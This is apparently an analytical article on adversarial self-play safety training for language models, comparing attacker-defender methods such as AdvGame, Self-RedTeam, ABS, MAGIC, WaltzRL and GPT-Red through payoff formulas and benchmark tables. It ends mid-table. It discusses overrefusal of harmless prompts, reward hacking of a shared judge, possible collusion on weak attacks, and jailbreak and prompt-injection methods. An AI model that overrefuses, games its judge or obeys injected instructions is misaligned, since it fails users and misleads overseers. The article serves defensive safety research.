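loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser))])

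The penalty for drift is built into this formula through β, which Paulus and colleagues set to 0.1.

AdvGame keeps a running average of each model's weights, generates prompts and responses with the averaged copies rather than the newest weights, and returns those copies as the finished models. The decay rate is 0.95. By convention, the average would then keep 95 percent of its old value at each step, but the update rule printed in the paper gives that share to the newest weights.

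### A unique equilibrium, if the defender knows the seed

The penalty for drift also supports an argument that the game has only one equilibrium. For a given seed, label and prompt, the attacker has already moved, so the defender faces an ordinary maximisation problem. The penalty makes that problem strictly concave, so exactly one distribution of responses is best, given by the formula for π\*. The attacker's problem against this defender has the same form, so it also has exactly one solution. For the IPO variant of AdvGame, which optimises preferences directly, Paulus and colleagues reach the same conclusion using Sion's minimax theorem, a generalisation of von Neumann's.

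A unique equilibrium would rule out a second, collusive equilibrium like those a large enough bonus can create. It would also prevent the problem La Malfa and colleagues identified, where a defender refuses harmless prompts that the attacker never sends. The penalised attacker keeps some probability on every prompt its reference model could write, so a needless refusal always lowers the defender's payoff, if only slightly.

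The argument assumes the defender knows the original seed, but a real defender sees only the prompt. Suppose the attacker asks which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed. That question could come from a benign seed about household safety or a harmful one about poisoning someone. The idealised defender answers in the first case and deflects in the second, although the wording is identical. A real defender has to treat the two alike. Its best response therefore depends on how often the attacker uses that wording for each purpose, and uniqueness no longer follows.

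The proof also assumes that the probability of every response to every prompt can be adjusted freely, but in a neural network, changing one of these probabilities changes many others.

Even at the idealised equilibrium, and without any collusion, the defender can keep some of a weak starting model's bad behaviour. If the invented deflection scores are divided by ten, β is 0.1, and the reference model is equally likely to write each of the four responses, the equilibrium defender writes the good deflection about 95 percent of the time and the half-compliant mixture about 5 percent. If the reference model were instead twenty times as likely to write the mixture as the good deflection, the defender would write the two about equally often.

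### Results against fixed and adaptive attacks

Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen they used the released Self-RedTeam model, and for Llama they trained one from the public code. The table's first four rows are attack success rates, so lower is better. The next two are shares of benign prompts answered, and the last four measure general ability.

| Test | Qwen, original | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
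|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6 | 22.0 | 1.2 | 29.7 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| WildJailbreak, benign | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| XSTest, benign | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |
| MMLU | 71.8 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 64.8 | 69.1 |
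| IFBench | 29.4 | 25.9 | 30.7 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 26.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 29.9 | 28.6 | 27.6 | 29.9 | 13.1 | 32.8 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

On Qwen, AdvGame sharply reduced attack success on all four tests, but compliance with harmless requests on WildJailbreak fell by 5.6 points. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed. A Qwen model of the same size fell from 79.5 to 72.6 on MMLU when Wang and colleagues trained it with payoffs that never reward helpfulness. AdvGame also raised scores on Arena-Hard, where a judge model rates answers to difficult user requests. This may be because the training judge rewards readable, engaged responses.

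The Llama results are more mixed. AdvGame did little against DAN, a collection of user-written jailbreaks shared online, while Self-RedTeam did better. The Self-RedTeam results for Llama may also understate the method, because Liu and colleagues reported 90.8 percent benign compliance on WildJailbreak for their own Llama model, compared with 72.8 percent for the version Paulus and colleagues trained.

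Fixed test prompts can miss weaknesses that an adaptive attacker would find. PAIR and TAP, two methods in which a language model keeps revising an attack, succeeded 7.2 and 10.0 percent of the time against Qwen trained with AdvGame, compared with 37.2 and 40.3 percent against Qwen trained with Self-RedTeam. AdvGame had no advantage on Qwen against GCG, an automated string search, which succeeded 25.3 percent of the time against AdvGame and 23.4 percent against Self-RedTeam. GCG produces unreadable text, which AdvGame's attacker rarely writes.

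These tests also provide some evidence against collusion between the two roles. If the attacker had settled into weak attacks, it would do badly against other models, and outside attackers would easily break its partner. With ten attempts per request, AdvGame's attacker broke the original Qwen model on 55.6 percent of requests, more than PAIR's 45.0 or TAP's 48.8. It also broke Self-RedTeam's Qwen defender on 40.9 percent. It succeeded against its own training partner on 11.3 percent, about as often as TAP did.

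### How much of the improvement comes from the payoffs?

AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in its payoffs, but also in its judge, its training algorithm and its use of separate models. Tests of altered versions on Qwen help separate the effects of some of these differences. All columns except the last show attack success rates.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
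| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 52.2 |
| AdvGame-GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 | 51.5 |
| AdvGame with DPO (full method) | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| AdvGame with IPO | 4.7 | 7.8 | 13.0 | 64.4 |
| Full method, attacker fixed | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 61.8 |
| Full method, pointwise judge | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 | 56.3 |
| Full method, no weight averaging | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 60.6 |

AdvGame-GRPO is the variant closest to Self-RedTeam. It has the new payoffs and separate models, but it learns from numerical scores and doesn't average its weights. GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, compares each output's score with the average for a group of outputs to the same input. On HarmBench, this variant closes only 1.9 points of the 12.1-point gap between Self-RedTeam and the full method. On WildJailbreak it closes 18.8 of 32.6 points, so HarmBench alone may understate the importance of the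 changes. Neither figure isolates the effect of the payoffs, because the two systems also use different judges.

The run with a fixed attacker is better evidence. That attacker learned to produce the right output format but received no reward for successful attacks, so its payoff could not affect the result. The defender still reached 5.1 percent on HarmBench, compared with 4.7 percent when the attacker learned too. Training the attacker made more difference on WildJailbreak, where it lowered the rate from 16.6 to 8.5 percent. Most of the improvement over the original model therefore came from training the defender.

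Weight averaging mattered more than training the attacker. Without it, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 49.5 percent, higher than Self-RedTeam's, even though the payoffs were unchanged. Paulus and colleagues suggest that a model generating its own training data from its newest weights may overfit to recent changes. With GRPO, however, averaging raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 14.9 to 33.6 percent.

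Using a pointwise judge instead of a pairwise one tripled the HarmBench rate, from 4.7 to 14.1 percent. A pairwise judge reads two responses together and decides which is better. A pointwise judge scores each response alone, and the program then picks the one with the higher score. One possible reason for the increase is that a pointwise judge must apply the same standard in thousands of separate calls, so small inconsistencies can decide between similar responses.

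With the pointwise judge, the attacker and defender both got higher validation rewards than in the main run, but the defender did worse on the independent safety tests. Collusion through a shared judge would produce this pattern. It isn't proof, because the two runs' rewards came from different judges, and one may simply give higher scores. Paulus and colleagues interpret the result as reward hacking. They saw a similar rise in rewards when they replaced the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one. Scoring both runs' outputs with the same independent judge would show whether the rewards had really risen.

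Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable but did not claim it always would be. Bullwinkel and colleagues later used it to train stable attacker-defender pairs. They trained the attacker alone first, because the defender wins too easily when both roles start untrained, and they put each type of reward on a common scale before combining them. With a 14-billion-parameter attacker, their Qwen defender matched AdvGame's 4.7 percent on HarmBench but did worse on WildJailbreak (21.2 percent) and DAN (24.0 percent).

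The match on HarmBench is only approximate. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied AdvGame's results from the earlier paper, and the two teams obtained different scores for the same untrained model, 18.8 percent and 31.6 percent. In their own runs with three random seeds, Bullwinkel and colleagues found a standard deviation on WildJailbreak of 5.4 points for the full method and up to 16.9 points for altered versions. The AdvGame table gives only one figure for each version, so the 8.1-point benefit of training the attacker could be partly chance.

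### Overrefusal on Llama

AdvGame rewarded the attacker for provoking needless deflections, but the Llama defender's compliance with harmless requests fell from 98.8 to 69.9 percent on WildJailbreak. It rose from 84.4 to 88.0 percent on XSTest, which mostly tests whether alarming words cause a refusal. The harmless WildJailbreak prompts instead have the elaborate structure of a jailbreak.

Paulus and colleagues attribute the fall to a weak attacker. Harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks are difficult to write, and they argue that the Llama attacker produced too narrow a range of them. The defender would then have had little practice on the kinds of prompts in the benchmark. They note that Self-RedTeam also overrefused more on Llama than on Qwen, and suggest adding ready-made harmless prompts that are structured like jailbreaks.

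The attacker's ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because changing the learning algorithm also made the defender refuse far more. With the same payoffs and starting models, the IPO variant answered 78.8 percent of the benign prompts and the GRPO variant answered 45.6 percent. The GRPO defender also had the lowest attack success rate of the three on harmful WildJailbreak prompts, at 1.5 percent.

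An attacker that provokes overrefusal is not always necessary either. AdvGRPO's attacker works only on harmful objectives, and its defender learns helpfulness from a separate set of ordinary benign requests. After training against a 7-billion-parameter attacker, the Qwen defender answered 95.6 percent of WildJailbreak's benign prompts, close to AdvGame's 94.4 percent. With the stronger 14-billion-parameter attacker, it answered 88.8 percent, so the ordinary requests may not have been enough to balance harder attacks.

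### WaltzRL: two agents that cooperate

In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train two agents to cooperate instead of compete. In WaltzRL, a conversation agent drafts a response and a feedback agent labels it as unsafe, overrefusing or satisfactory. If the draft is satisfactory, the user receives it. Otherwise the feedback agent explains what to change, and the conversation agent revises the draft. Both agents remain in use after training, whereas AdvGame deploys only the defender.

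The conversation agent earns 1 for a response that is neither unsafe nor overrefusing and 0 for any other. The feedback agent's reward has three components:

reward = 0.65 × improvement × label + 0.25 × label + 0.1 × format

The improvement is the change in the conversation agent's reward after the feedback, which can be 1, 0 or −1. The label term is 1 if the feedback agent's assessment matches the judge's, and the format term is 1 if a program can read the output. The feedback agent first trains alone with this reward. Then both agents train together, and Zhang and colleagues remove the separate 0.25 term to avoid overfitting as bad drafts become rare.

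Zhang and colleagues intended the improvement term to penalise harmful feedback, but the formula cancels that penalty. Only a satisfactory draft can get worse, and the feedback agent comments on a satisfactory draft only if it has labelled it wrongly. The label term is then zero, which cancels the −1 penalty. In joint training, the feedback agent earns 0.1 whether it spoils a satisfactory draft or correctly leaves it alone.

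Cooperation doesn't give the two agents identical interests either. During joint training, the feedback agent earns 0.75 for repairing a bad draft but only 0.1 for approving a good one, so it would benefit if the conversation agent wrote bad drafts. The agents' combined reward for the draft and any revision is also higher for a bad draft followed by a repair (1.75) than for a good draft (1.1). But the conversation agent has no incentive to write bad drafts, because it earns nothing for them. As with the half-compliant response in AdvGame, the agent that would have to produce the undesirable outcome loses reward by doing so.

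WaltzRL reduced both kinds of error on Llama 3.1. Attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 39.0 to 4.6 percent, and overrefusal on OR-Bench fell from 45.3 to 9.9 percent. A comparison run trained the conversation agent alone with the same reward. Averaged over the test sets, the results were:

| System | Attack success rate | Overrefusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 26.5 | 25.7 |
| Conversation agent trained alone | 12.2 | 8.6 |
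| WaltzRL | 3.7 | 7.6 |

Most of the reduction in overrefusal came from training one model with a reward that counts both errors, using equal numbers of harmful and borderline prompts. The feedback agent contributed more to safety, reducing attack success from 12.2 to 3.7 percent.

WaltzRL avoids collusion between attacker and defender by having no attacker, so nothing in its training searches for new weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues tested it only on fixed prompts and acknowledge that adaptive attacks could be stronger. They also used WildGuard to label responses in both training and testing, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on that judge.

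## Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play: one model on both sides

La Malfa and colleagues make two criticisms of Self-RedTeam, which trains one model for both roles. They argue that its safety theorem covers a defender that refuses every request as well as a useful one, and that sharing weights reduces the pressure the attacker puts on the defender. Their alternative, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), keeps one underlying model but gives each role its own small set of trainable weights. ABS doesn't change the payoffs, so it addresses only the second criticism.

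### From refusing everything to answering perfectly

The first criticism concerns the idealised game behind the theorem, in which an unsafe response scores −1, a refusal 0, and any other safe response 0 or more. Here, a prompt is closed if no response to it scores above 0, as with a request for bomb-making instructions, and open if some safe, helpful answer scores above 0.

A defender that always refuses and an attacker that sends only closed prompts form a Nash equilibrium. The attacker cannot gain by changing strategy, because the score is 0 whatever it sends. The defender cannot gain either, because no response to a closed prompt scores above 0.

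An oracle is a defender that gives the highest-scoring response to every prompt, so no defender can do better against any attacker. The attacker does best by sending only closed prompts, because the oracle scores above 0 on open ones. This pair is also an equilibrium, with the same attacker and the same score of 0.

The same argument applies to every defender in between. If a defender averages at least 0 on each prompt, an attacker cannot push the score below 0, and against closed prompts the defender cannot raise it above 0. Liu and colleagues' theorem is the converse, that every equilibrium defender averages at least 0 on each prompt. So the equilibrium defenders are exactly the ones that meet the theorem's safety condition, however many open prompts they refuse. A designer therefore cannot tell how useful a defender is from the fact that training has reached an equilibrium.

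La Malfa and colleagues derive the always-refuse equilibrium under a more restrictive assumption, that the attacker stays close to a reference attacker that already sends closed prompts. They prove that moving the attacker a distance δ changes the average score by at most 2δ, where distance is total variation (half the sum of the absolute changes in the prompts' probabilities). This bound still allows the defender to gain up to 2δ by answering, so they also require the attacker to choose prompts that rule out any such gain. The restriction to nearby attackers is unnecessary, because the attacker gets the same score from every prompt when the defender always refuses.

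The stricter equilibrium in *MAGIC* requires a best response to every possible prompt, which selects the oracle. It also gives a stronger safety guarantee that covers each possible defender response, not just the average. A best response puts probability only on the highest-scoring responses, and the option to refuse ensures that the highest score is at least 0. A real language model can only approximate this, because it assigns some probability to almost every text.

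### Does always refusing survive the real payoffs?

A quarter of Self-RedTeam's training prompts are plain benign requests that the attacker cannot remove, so it cannot limit the defender to closed prompts. If a is the harm reward and b is the refusal reward, the defender earns a − b for refusing one of these requests and a + b for answering it harmlessly. A defender that refuses everything could gain 2b on each of these requests by answering only them, which averages b/2 across all prompts. Always refusing is therefore not a best response to any attacker, provided the defender can recognise these requests and answer them safely.

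Suppose the judge would find a share h of the defender's answers to these requests harmful. Answering then earns a + b − 2ah on average, which is more than a refusal earns when h is below b/a. MAGIC uses the same two rewards, with a = 1 and b = 0.5, so answering earns more than refusing if the judge finds fewer than half of the answers harmful. For ordinary benign requests, h should be close to zero.

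A narrower version of the criticism still holds, because rewards on plain prompts don't determine how the defender should treat disguised ones. Suppose the attacker learned to rewrite harmful and benign seeds so that the judge could tell the rewritten prompts apart but the defender could not. Half of these prompts would be harmful, and refusing all of them would be a best response. The attacker would then average −a on them, rather than the −a − b it would average against a defender that told them apart perfectly. Training could settle on a defender that answers plain questions and refuses anything resembling a jailbreak.

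One MAGIC experiment produced a defender much like this by training a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on plain harmful and benign prompts, with no attacker. The model answered 99.6 percent of the benign prompts in XSTest, which are plainly worded, but only 49.6 percent of those in WildJailbreak, which look like jailbreaks. A Llama model trained the same way answered 96.4 and 51.2 percent. But when Liu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on plain prompts without an attacker, it answered 98.5 percent of WildJailbreak's benign prompts. Unlike MAGIC, they had the defender reason before answering and penalized it for drifting from the original model. Training on plain benign prompts can prevent this kind of overrefusal, but doesn't do so reliably.

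### What one update does to both roles

The second criticism is about gradients. The gradient of a quantity is the direction of change in the weights that raises it fastest. Write r for the defender's score in a round, −r for the attacker's, and π for the probability the model gives to a text. When one model plays both roles, La Malfa and colleagues write the combined update as

average of r × [∇ log π(response | prompt) − ∇ log π(prompt)]

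where ∇ denotes the gradient. The first term changes how the model responds and the second changes which attacks it writes.

If the attack fails, r is positive, and the update makes the safe response more probable and the attack less probable. If the attack succeeds, r is negative, and the update makes the harmful response less probable and the attack more probable. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the first update discourages the search for stronger attacks, while the second reinforces an attack and removes the weakness it exploited. They expect the model to stagnate with both roles compromised, an outcome they call self-consistency.

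The signs alone do not establish this. An attacker with its own weights also learns by making failed attacks less probable and successful ones more probable, and ABS uses the same rule. Self-RedTeam also compares each reward with the average for that role, so a failed attack can become more probable if it scored above that average. In the idealised game, a refused closed prompt scores 0 and causes no update. The first case arises for harmful prompts only under the payoffs used in training, where a correct refusal earns a + b. Any damage from sharing weights must come from side effects, in which a change meant to improve the defender also alters the attacks, or the reverse.

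La Malfa and colleagues try to capture these side effects with a first-order expansion. Let J_D be the defender's average score and J_A the attacker's. After a step of size η along the defender's gradient,

J_A after ≈ J_A before + η × (∇J_A · ∇J_D)

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. It is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that when the gradients are aligned, improving the defender also raises the attacker's objective.

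In a zero-sum game this cannot happen. J_A equals −J_D for every setting of the weights, so ∇J_A equals −∇J_D. The inner product of the two gradients is therefore −|∇J_D|², which is never positive. Adding the two full gradients would give zero, so the model would learn nothing.

The combined update is nonzero because training credits each role only for the tokens it wrote. Let g_D be the gradient of the defender's score through the responses, and g_A the gradient of the attacker's score through the attacks. The full gradient of the defender's score is g_D − g_A, but training moves the weights along g_D + g_A. The inner product g_D · g_A measures how much a defender update changes the attacker's strength against a frozen defender, and equally how much an attacker update changes the defender's strength against a frozen attacker. When it is negative, each role's learning undoes some of the other's.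 It is zero if the roles have separate weights.

In an invented example, a model has two weights, with g_D = (2, 0) and g_A = (−1, 1), so g_D · g_A = −2. The table shows the first-order effects of one combined step, in multiples of η. The entries for separate weights use gradients of the same lengths.

| | Shared weights | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's gain against a frozen defender | 0 | 2 |
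| Defender's gain against a frozen attacker | 2 | 4 |
| Change in the defender's score in the game | 2 | 2 |

With shared weights, the attacker makes no progress and the defender makes half as much as with separate weights, but the game score changes by the same amount in both cases. The score change is the same whenever both roles have the same step size, because (g_D − g_A) · (g_D + g_A) equals |g_D|² − |g_A|², so the interference cancels. The interference therefore can't be detected from the training rewards, at least to first order. Detecting it requires opponents from outside the training run.

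### How far separate instructions help

The derivation leaves out the instructions that assign the model its role. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker's instructions are to rewrite a prompt as a red-teaming assistant, while the defender receives the prompt as a user's question. A large network can behave very differently in these two contexts, and an update made in one may have little effect in the other. If the two contexts depended on entirely different weights, the model would learn as if it were two separate models. A developer could estimate the strength of the coupling by computing g_D · g_A on batches from a training run. Neither Liu and colleagues nor La Malfa and colleagues report this measurement.

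The indirect evidence varies by model family: Llama's habit of refusing carried over to the attacker, while Qwen's hardly did. Liu and colleagues compared two Llama checkpoints from runs with the same random seed for the prompts. After 200 steps, one attacker had begun to refuse and the other had not. The model with the refusing attacker was slightly safer as a defender (26.2 versus 33.2 percent attack success rate on WildJailbreak) and answered slightly fewer benign prompts (80.8 versus 84.4 percent). A refusal habit shared by both roles would produce this pattern, but both differences are within the usual spread between checkpoints. La Malfa and colleagues tested only Qwen models, so refusals by the attacker are unlikely to explain their results.

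### Two adapters on a frozen model

ABS builds each role's adapter with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which replaces a weight matrix W in the base model with W + BA. W stays fixed, and training changes only B and A, two thin matrices whose shared dimension is the adapter's rank. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million parameters, while B and A at rank 16 contain about 131,000 in total. ABS adds 0.9 to 3.3 percent to the base model's parameter count.

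Attacker updates change only the attacker's adapter and defender updates only the defender's, so g_D · g_A is zero by construction. Liu and colleagues use a single model partly because two full models would need about twice the memory, which ABS also avoids. Their other reason is that a model attacking itself can find its own blind spots. ABS partly preserves this advantage, since both adapters start from the same base.

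La Malfa and colleagues kept Self-RedTeam's instructions, seeds and training judge, and compared ABS with the Self-RedTeam models that Liu and colleagues trained from Qwen 2.5. The first five rows are attack success rates, the next two are shares of benign prompts answered, and the last is average accuracy on five tests of reasoning and reading.

| Test | 3B, Self-RedTeam | 3B, ABS | 7B, Self-RedTeam | 7B, ABS | 14B, Self-RedTeam | 14B, ABS |
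|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, disguised | 23.4 | 12.2 | 17.8 | 16.9 | 11.6 | 13.1 |
| WildGuardTest, plain | 5.6 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 88.5 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 75.6 | 66.1 | 70.6 |
| DAN | 60.3 | 32.0 | 42.3 | 38.3 | 46.7 | 44.6 |
| HarmBench | 15.6 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 5.6 | 9.3 |
| WildJailbreak, benign | 100.0 | 98.4 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
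| XSTest, benign | 93.2 | 95.2 | 88.8 | 88.4 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Reasoning and reading | 67.1 | 73.8 | 81.8 | 84.7 | 87.8 | 87.4 |

ABS is clearly safer at 3 billion parameters, and the results are mixed at 7 billion. At 14 billion, Self-RedTeam has the lower attack success rate on four of the five tests. A larger network may have more room to keep the two roles apart, so that sharing it between them does less harm. Another possible explanation is that full training does more damage to a small model. For example, the 3-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam model fell from 69.9 to 50.3 percent on a test of common sense, while the ABS model scored 70.0.

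La Malfa and colleagues describe Self-RedTeam as a "blunt instrument" that sacrifices compliance with benign requests, but the evidence for this is weak for models above 3 billion parameters. They cite an XSTest score of 91.5 percent for the 7-billion-parameter ABS model but report 88.4 percent in their main results. At 88.4 percent, the ABS model answered one fewer of the 250 prompts than Self-RedTeam did.

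Self-RedTeam may also look weaker in this comparison than it is. In La Malfa and colleagues' results, training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's attack success rate on the harmful WildJailbreak prompts by 17 points. In the figures from Liu and colleagues, the AdvGame paper and *MAGIC*, the reduction is 26 to 38 points.

The ABS results depend heavily on the adapter's rank and the length of training. At 3 billion parameters, using a rank of 16 instead of 32 gave an attack success rate of 86.7 percent on WildJailbreak, close to Self-RedTeam's 88.5. At 7 billion, the model trained with a rank of 32 worked after 50 steps but had collapsed by step 100. La Malfa and colleagues report that collapsed models typically produce strings of exclamation marks. The safety tests still scored the collapsed model as failing on every harmful WildJailbreak prompt, so a high attack success rate does not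 necessarily mean that a model gives harmful help.

ABS also differs from Self-RedTeam in two ways, by separating the roles and by limiting training to small adapters. A run in which one adapter played both roles would distinguish the effects of these changes, but the published comparison doesn't include one. Wang and colleagues compared shared and separate weights in their own system and found the separate models slightly easier to attack.

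### A tournament between attackers and defenders

La Malfa and colleagues also tested each method's attacker against the other method's defender. This cross-play can reveal interference that training rewards would not. They used 100 harmful requests at each of the two smaller model sizes, and GPT-5.4 counted an attack as successful only if the defender gave substantive harmful help. In a second test, both attackers faced the original Qwen model. The figures are attack success rates.

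| Attacker | Defender | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | Self-RedTeam | 17 | 18 |
| Self-RedTeam | ABS | 6 | 6 |
| ABS | Original model | 35 | 24 |
| Self-RedTeam | Original model | 18 | 9 |

With 100 requests, the 11-point gap in the first test at 3 billion parameters has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20 points, so it is probably real but could be small. The two results also differ in both attacker and defender, so the gap could come from a stronger ABS attacker, a weaker Self-RedTeam defender, or both. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the shared-model defender is "markedly more permissive", but testing that would require running the same attacker against both defenders.

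The second test isolates the attacker, and the ABS attacker does better at both model sizes. Combining the two tests gives a rough comparison of the defenders. At 3 billion parameters, Self-RedTeam's attacks succeeded 18 percent of the time against the original model and 6 percent against the ABS defender, a reduction of two-thirds. The success rate of ABS attacks fell from 35 percent against the original model to 17 percent against the Self-RedTeam defender, a reduction of about half. At 7 billion, the reductions were a third for the ABS defender and a quarter for the Self-RedTeam defender. The defenders therefore look fairly similar, and most of the gap in the tournament probably comes from the attackers.

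The attackers differ partly in basic competence. GPT-5.4 reviewed the attacks and found that Self-RedTeam's smallest attacker often produced advice about prompts, such as a suggestion to add more detail, instead of a prompt. At 7 billion parameters, its prompts were coherent but poorly disguised and short, averaging 90 tokens compared with 251 for ABS. The smallest attacker's failures are consistent with defender updates eroding its skills, but they could also come from the general damage that full training did to that model. At 14 billion parameters, the attacks were similar in length, at 122 and 136 tokens, and there was no tournament at that size.

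Liu and colleagues found that self-play made attacks more varied, which may seem to contradict the claim that shared weights hold back exploration. They measured variety as 2 to the power H, where H is the entropy of the tactics in bits. This is the number of equally common tactics that would be just as varied. The self-play attacker had 4.6 effective tactics, compared with 1.9 for an attacker trained alone. The trained attacker's prompts also had a higher perplexity under the original model than that model's own prompts (24.7 against 8.6), so training did lead the attacker to write prompts that the original model was less likely to produce.

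The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The attacker trained alone faced a fixed defender, so the one tactic it relied on kept working. The experiment by Liu and colleagues is evidence that a changing defender forces an attacker to diversify, even when the two share weights. The comparison between ABS and Self-RedTeam, which both have a changing defender, is about what is lost by sharing weights. ABS attacks repeated fewer phrases at every size, but comparing the attacks by meaning, using embeddings, showed no consistent difference in variety.

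### MAGIC: two complete models

MAGIC separates the roles more than ABS does by training the attacker and defender as two complete models. It freezes one while updating the other and switches every 15 steps. An ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to write attacks, so before the game starts, the attacker learns from examples of 20 rewriting techniques, with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge is Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier.

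The payoffs resemble Self-RedTeam's, with one important difference. The refusal reward, as *MAGIC* defines it, depends on whether the original seed was harmful, and the attacker receives no faithfulness reward. Suppose the attacker turns a benign question about how locks work into a request for help with a burglary. If the defender refuses, the refusal counts as needless and the attacker gets −0.5, rather than the −1.5 it would get for a faithful rewrite that the defender answered. The attacker can gain this way even when the judge is perfect, whereas in Self-RedTeam it needs the judge to make a mistake. It can also gain by softening a harmful seed into a harmless request. The defender then earns 1.5 for refusing the harmless request and 0.5 for answering it, so training encourages overrefusal. The attacker is instructed to stay faithful, but its reward does not enforce this.

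However, MAGIC's Qwen defenders were much safer than Self-RedTeam's in MAGIC's own tests. The first three rows of the table are attack success rates, the next two are shares of benign prompts answered, and the last is a win rate for general chat quality.

| Test | 7B, original | 7B, Self-RedTeam | 7B, MAGIC | 14B, original | 14B, Self-RedTeam | 14B, MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, disguised | 36.5 | 25.5 | 2.3 | 22.8 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
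| WildJailbreak, harmful | 70.1 | 44.2 | 19.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 | 7.6 |
| HarmBench, disguised | 36.3 | 23.7 | 5.5 | 17.1 | 8.3 | 1.3 |
| WildJailbreak, benign | 99.2 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 94.4 |
| XSTest, benign | 94.0 | 90.4 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 92.4 | 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.7 | 34.3 | 33.2 | 38.1 | 42.5 | 31.0 |

The improvement had little downside at 7 billion parameters, but at 14 billion the model became less willing to answer benign prompts and its chat quality fell by seven points.

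The choice of judge accounts for some of MAGIC's apparent gain. Qwen3Guard was the judge in both training and these tests. On HarmBench's plain requests, it gave attack success rates of 25.0 percent for the original 7-billion-parameter model and 1.9 percent for the MAGIC version. With GPT-4o as the judge on the same kind of test, the rates were 25.6 and 13.4 percent. The two judges' results are close for the original model but differ sevenfold for MAGIC, which could mean that the defender learned to give responses that Qwen3Guard in particular rates as safe. But the results also differ for Self-RedTeam, at 4.7 percent with Qwen3Guard and 19.4 percent with GPT-4o, and its training used WildGuard. GPT-4o may count more borderline responses as failures, and these make up a larger share of the failures once training has removed the obvious ones. MAGIC still improves on the original model when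 GPT-4o is the judge, but by a smaller margin.

These results don't isolate the effect of separating the models, because MAGIC also changes the judge, the training algorithm and the attacker's initial training. Its ablations vary the attacker, but none of them shares weights between the roles. When the attacker was fixed after its initial training, WildJailbreak attacks on the 7-billion-parameter defender succeeded 12.7 percent of the time, compared with 19.8 percent for the full method. But that defender answered only 81.2 percent of XSTest's benign prompts, compared with 94.5 percent, and its chat score fell to 23.5. Training the attacker mainly kept the defender useful in MAGIC, whereas in AdvGame it mainly made the defender safer.

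The MAGIC attacker did become stronger in general. On 600 harmful requests, with one rewrite each, it succeeded against the original Qwen model 58.0 percent of the time, while an untrained attacker succeeded 37.3 percent of the time. It also did better than the untrained attacker against Llama, Mistral and Gemini models that it had never trained with. It succeeded 9.0 percent of the time against its own training partner, and the untrained attacker succeeded 10.5 percent of the time. The trained attacker's score against its partner is therefore low because the defender resists both attackers, and there is no sign that the attacker had learned to make weak attacks.

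## GPT-Red: asymmetric rewards in a large training run

GPT-Red is an attacker that OpenAI trained against many defenders and then used to make its GPT-5.6 models harder to attack. The training focused mostly on prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions that conflict with the ones a model should follow. A direct injection comes in a user's message and is meant to override the developer's rules. An indirect injection is placed in material the model reads while working, such as an email or a web page.

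A model that encounters an indirect prompt injection is already working on a task, such as finding a figure in a company's files. It can fail by obeying the attacker, by not completing the task, or both, so the designer has to decide how the reward combines the two failures.

### Who earns what

Each round of indirect injection starts from an ordinary training task. The attacker may edit one designated item, such as a single tool response, and can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. The defender then continues the task from the point where the attack appears. Wallace and colleagues discard the test runs and score only this final run, so the defender's responses to drafts don't affect its reward.

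The rewards differ between three kinds of task:

| Task | What earns the attacker a reward | What earns the defender a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | The defender carries out the planted goal | Resisting the attack and completing the original job |
| Direct injection | The defender breaks a higher-priority rule | Keeping the rule |
| Harmful request | A response close to the most harmful possible answer | A response far from it |

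Wallace and colleagues call the rewards "typically asymmetric", but they also say that the two roles' rewards are often symmetric for direct injections. On harmful requests, the attacker tries to raise a score that the defender tries to lower. The asymmetry therefore seems to come mainly from the original task, since only the defender is rewarded for completing it.

### Separate and joint rewards

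Suppose a successful attack earns the attacker one point. The defender could earn one point for resisting the attack and another for completing its task, or one point only if it does both. The table shows both versions, with the attacker's payoff first.

| | Separate rewards, job done | Separate rewards, job not done | Joint reward, job done | Joint reward, job not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack fails** | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
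| **Attack succeeds** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

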